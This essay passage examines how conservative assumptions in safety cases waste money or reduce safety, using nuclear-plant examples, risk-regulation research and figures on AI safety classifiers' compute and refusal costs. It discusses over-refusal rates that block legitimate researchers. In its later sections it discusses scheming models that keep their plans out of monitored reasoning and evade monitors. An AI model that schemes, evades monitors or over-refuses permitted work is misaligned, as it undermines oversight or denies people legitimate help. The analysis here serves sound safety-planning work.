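The savings depend on having many inputs. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, a planner with n inputs has to assume that about 1 + 2.33 × √n of them go wrong (this number is Γ). For 2,000 inputs, Γ is 105, or about 5% of them. For 200 it is 34, and for ten it is more than eight. A planner with only five inputs has to assume that all five go wrong. Most arguments about AI safety depend on a handful of major assumptions, so developers can't expect savings as large as those in the packing example.

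The figures for the chance of failure also hold only if the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. An opponent who could tamper with the objects would make as many as possible too heavy. A designer can still use Γ against an opponent, but must then base it on how much the opponent can do. For example, a company might assume that an intruder could disable any two of its eight safeguards but no more. This is the same kind of assumption as the limit of f faulty machines in a Byzantine system. The company can't derive this limit from a statistical rule, so it needs another reason to think that the intruder could not disable a third safeguard.

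### Equipment that nobody needed

The Safety Case Forum collected cases from British nuclear sites in which too much caution wasted money or created a new danger. At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel as it moved up a ramp, so the operator installed an interlock to keep the area's door locked whenever radiation was high. When staff tested it by bringing real fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working properly, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trigger it or to be a concern.

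At another site, the designers of a tank for self-heating radioactive liquid provided four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid it might hold. The liquid became too cold, so the operators shut off two coils and ran the other two at low flow. They also wrote an instruction for bringing a disused coil back into service. Nobody seems to have considered that the disused coil might have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, in which case restarting it would have sent that liquid beyond the shielding. Safety reviewers later spotted the problem, and the operators withdrew the instruction before any harm occurred.

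In a third case, a store held self-heating packages of radioactive material. Analysts asked specialists whether the packages might release any of it if the ventilation failed. After four weeks, the specialists answered that they could not prove a release was impossible. The analysts therefore assumed it would happen and spent several more weeks working out what to do. They concluded that the store needed another fan on a separate electricity supply, with its own backup generator. They also planned strict rules for operators, limits on fan maintenance and an emergency procedure that staff would have to practise every year.

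They went back to the specialists only then, and found that the specialists had done very little work on the question. The specialists had left out heat loss by conduction through solid materials, had assumed that nobody would ever restore the ventilation, and had not looked closely at how hot the packages would have to become before releasing anything. A fuller calculation showed that no release could reasonably occur.

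When the specialists said "We cannot prove that it is impossible," the analysts learned more about how hard the specialists had looked than about the store. For the same reason, an AI company that says it cannot rule out a dangerous ability should also say how hard it has tried. OpenAI followed up its statement about Astra with better tests, which confirmed the danger. If the tests had found nothing, the company could have relaxed some of its controls.

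The Forum does not think analysts should always go back to the specialists. A conservative assumption does little harm when it doesn't change what anyone has to do. If the store had easily met its safety limits even with a release, nobody would have needed to know whether one could happen.

Analysts can find out which assumptions do change the decision by carrying out a sensitivity analysis, in which they alter one input at a time. Suppose a conservative calculation gives a dose of 60 mSv, and anything above 20 requires a full study of the plant's defences. The analyst replaces each cautious input in turn with its best estimate:

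| Input changed to its best estimate | New dose |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 50 mSv |
| Amount of material | 40 mSv |
| Fraction released | 12 mSv |

Only the fraction released can take the dose below 20 by itself, so the operator should pay for a better measurement of that fraction first. If the measurement confirms the cautious value, the study is probably worth doing.

The Forum advises analysts to look especially hard for excessive caution when a dose comes out just above the threshold, between 20 and 40 mSv. This saves effort but could introduce a bias, because analysts who look for mistakes only when they dislike the answer will mostly find mistakes in one direction. They should look just as hard for optimistic assumptions, especially when a dose comes out just below the threshold.

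Optimistic assumptions can also cause large errors. The Forum describes an analyst who learned that a building had had two fires in ten years. The analyst argued that the operator had since prevented any more, and assumed one fire every 10,000 years. That was 2,000 times lower than the recorded rate of one every five years. An error of that size would more than cancel the combined effect of three inputs that were each ten times too high.

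### What AI safeguards cost

The most detailed published measurements of an AI safeguard's drawbacks are for the classifiers Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype designed to stop as many attacks as possible. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prototype also took a lot of computing power and might not have been practical to deploy.

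Sharma and colleagues then trained a cheaper version that covered chemical weapons. It increased the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was about 19 in their sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. But a company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would have to spend another $237 million a year.

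*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this cost by examining most traffic only briefly. A very small program called a probe checks numbers that the model already produces while writing an answer, so it needs almost no extra computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. It can be set to flag traffic readily because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

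| Design | Computing, compared with the older design | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads them together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design was also the hardest for testers to break. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using it to protect Claude Opus 4 would take about 1% more computing. The hypothetical company would pay about $10 million a year for the extra computing instead of $237 million.

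The fall in refusals is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from a refusal rate of 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% now. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which would make the fall about a third. These rates also include any requests that the classifiers were right to block.

The cheaper safeguard makes the conservative assumption easier to justify. Suppose the classifiers would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. At $237 million a year, they are worth having if the yearly chance of that loss is above about 0.47%. At $10 million a year, the threshold falls to 0.02%. A company can therefore get more protection from the same budget by making its safeguards more efficient, without first agreeing on how dangerous its model is.

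But the average refusal rate can be low even when a few people are refused often. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions. If biology researchers sent one request in 1,000 and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers blocked half of their requests. Companies should therefore publish refusal rates for the scientists most likely to be affected as well as the overall rate.

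*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. So Anthropic had decided that most of its earlier blocks weren't worth keeping, but virologists who develop vaccines still couldn't get the model's help with that work.

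Safeguards also take people's time. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the 2025 prototype and paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. A public demonstration took roughly another 3,700 hours and cost $55,000 in prizes, and testing the 2026 system took about 1,700 hours. These figures leave out the engineers who built the classifiers, but they are still small compared with the six months and hundreds of people that Anthropic needed for its first sabotage report, or with a delay of six weeks or more in training a model.

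### How caution can reduce safety

Conservative assumptions can waste money, and Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that they can also leave people in more danger. In their example, substance A is twice as likely to cause cancer as substance B. Regulators overestimate the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten, so B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides, regulators may ban B, and farmers will use more of A.

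Regulators exaggerate risks most where they know least, so they can end up ranking risks in the wrong order, which wouldn't happen if they exaggerated every risk by the same amount. Analysts know roughly how many people die in car crashes, so even a cautious one can't overstate the number by much. Estimates of the cancer risk from a chemical often differed by a factor of 100 or more, so a cautious analyst could overstate that risk by much more.

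Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how this nearly confused a debate about lead in petrol. In 1985 the EPA decided to reduce it sharply. The agency estimated that 150,000 fewer children would have potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and that the change might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that petrol with less lead might contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

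The two estimates were not comparable. For benzene, the EPA had taken results from workers exposed to very high levels and extended them to the whole population, at levels thousands of times lower. For lead, it had counted only harm that researchers had observed near the levels people actually encountered, and its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Even so, it estimated that benzene from service stations would cause fewer than four cancer cases a year, so the right choice was still clear. If the two estimates had been closer, the extra caution about benzene might have kept lead in petrol.

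AI developers face the same problem when they compare scheming with recklessness. They have records of reckless models but know much less about scheming ones, so cautious estimates would exaggerate the danger from scheming more than the danger from recklessness.

A company may also demand more evidence about a new model than about the one it would replace. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that regulators required proof of safety for new products but let existing ones stay on sale, often without any assessment. If a company holds back a new model, its customers will keep using the old one, which may behave worse. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, Astra behaved much better than its predecessor. The company should compare the new model's risks with those of the old one, as well as with a fixed limit.

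Worst-case reasoning can also make people reject the safer of two options. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A gives a person a one in 10,000 chance of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving that person a one in 1,000 chance of cancer. Someone who looks only at the worst case will choose A. But the overall chance of cancer from B is 5% of one in 1,000, or one in 20,000, which is half the risk from A.

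The same reasoning can lead developers to dismiss a safeguard that is easy to implement because it fails in the worst case. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may be useless against a schemer that keeps its plans out of the text. Suppose that schemers would cause 5% of serious incidents and reckless models the other 95%, and that the monitor would stop 80% of the reckless models' incidents. It would prevent 76% of all serious incidents, but a team that assumed every model was a schemer would see no benefit in it.

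The team could instead judge each safeguard by the danger it is meant to address, as Vestal did when he used different time estimates for different flight software. It would still need a safeguard that works against a schemer, but it could also build the monitor, as long as its argument that a schemer would fail did not rely on it.

Defenders of worst-case reasoning could reply that a disaster that kills everyone is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, because nobody is left to recover. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, but they are writing mainly about scattered cases of cancer. Extinction is different, since it would also prevent all future lives. Their advice about the calculation is still sound. People who care more about one kind of harm should give it more weight without changing its probability,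 which in the break-even sum means raising L and not p. Otherwise, colleagues who need the probability for another purpose will use a number with someone's values hidden in it.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that regulators use the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, the average is about two in 100,000. This is about a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. They admit that some of the probabilities would have to come from experts' personal judgement. The same is true of most AI risks, so a team may sensibly use a range of estimates, but it should calculate the range in the same way for every danger it compares.

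### When people stop believing the warnings

Repeated exaggeration also makes people take warnings less seriously. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected that officials who knew risk estimates were too high would discount them and rely more on what was affordable or politically convenient. If officials divide every estimate by ten, an analyst who reports a serious danger honestly will make it look minor.

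The Safety Case Forum lists disbelief among a plant's staff and owners as a symptom of too much caution. In one old building, engineers would not confirm that the roof would stay up if the ventilation system lowered the air pressure inside too far. Yet nobody limited how many people could work on the roof, so apparently nobody was worried. Staff learn from cases like this that they can ignore a formal warning, and they may ignore the next one when the danger is real.

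In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration argued that Congress might be wrong to think that risk assessors exaggerate. This view is worth taking seriously because an assessment can contain many cautious numbers and still miss a danger completely, as happened when analysts concentrated on large pipe breaks. Nobody can count the dangers that analysts didn't think of, whereas critics can easily count the cautious assumptions in a document.

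This is a reason to keep some overall margin, but not to exaggerate the dangers analysts have thought of, because overestimating one danger may not protect against another. Independent layers of defence, such as the strong containment at Three Mile Island, are more likely to help with something unexpected.

### A register of assumptions

Most of these remedies require a team to know which assumptions it has made. The Forum warns that analysts can lose track of assumptions they adopted only for convenience, because these do no harm at first. When a later change to the plant makes one expensive, somebody has to search the whole analysis to find it.

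A register would solve this problem. For each assumption, the team would record what it really believes, why it assumed something else, which decisions depend on it and what evidence would change it. An AI developer's register might include these entries:

| Assumption | What the team believes | Reason for assuming it | Decisions that depend on it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can help a novice make a biological weapon | Uncertain | Tests could not rule it out | Filters, protection of the weights | Trials in which novices attempt harmless substitute tasks |
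| The model is trying to evade its monitors | Unlikely | Nobody can measure its aims | Permissions, tests of the monitors | A reliable test for hidden aims |
| Attackers know how the filter works | Probably true within a year | Details leak | Tests of the filter | Nothing likely |
| Every user is equally suspicious | False | One rule is easier to run | How strict the filter is | A way to vet laboratories |

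The team should fund better tests of how much the model helps with weapons, because the results could change what the team does. It should keep the assumption about attackers without spending more time on it. It could drop the assumption about users as soon as vetting them is less of a burden than refusing their requests, as Anthropic did when it exempted approved organisations from its filters.

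The register would also make it easier to spot double counting, such as when a team cites its caution about novices to excuse both a weak filter and weak account checks. If two assumptions are used in the same calculation, a reviewer can ask whether both could be true at once and how much they exaggerate the result together.

A long register can go unread. The team could reduce this risk by giving each entry an owner and a review date, and by starting with the assumptions that a sensitivity analysis has shown to matter. If the AI model is changing quickly, the team should review the entries before each major release, because an assumption that was cautious for the last model may simply be accurate for the next.
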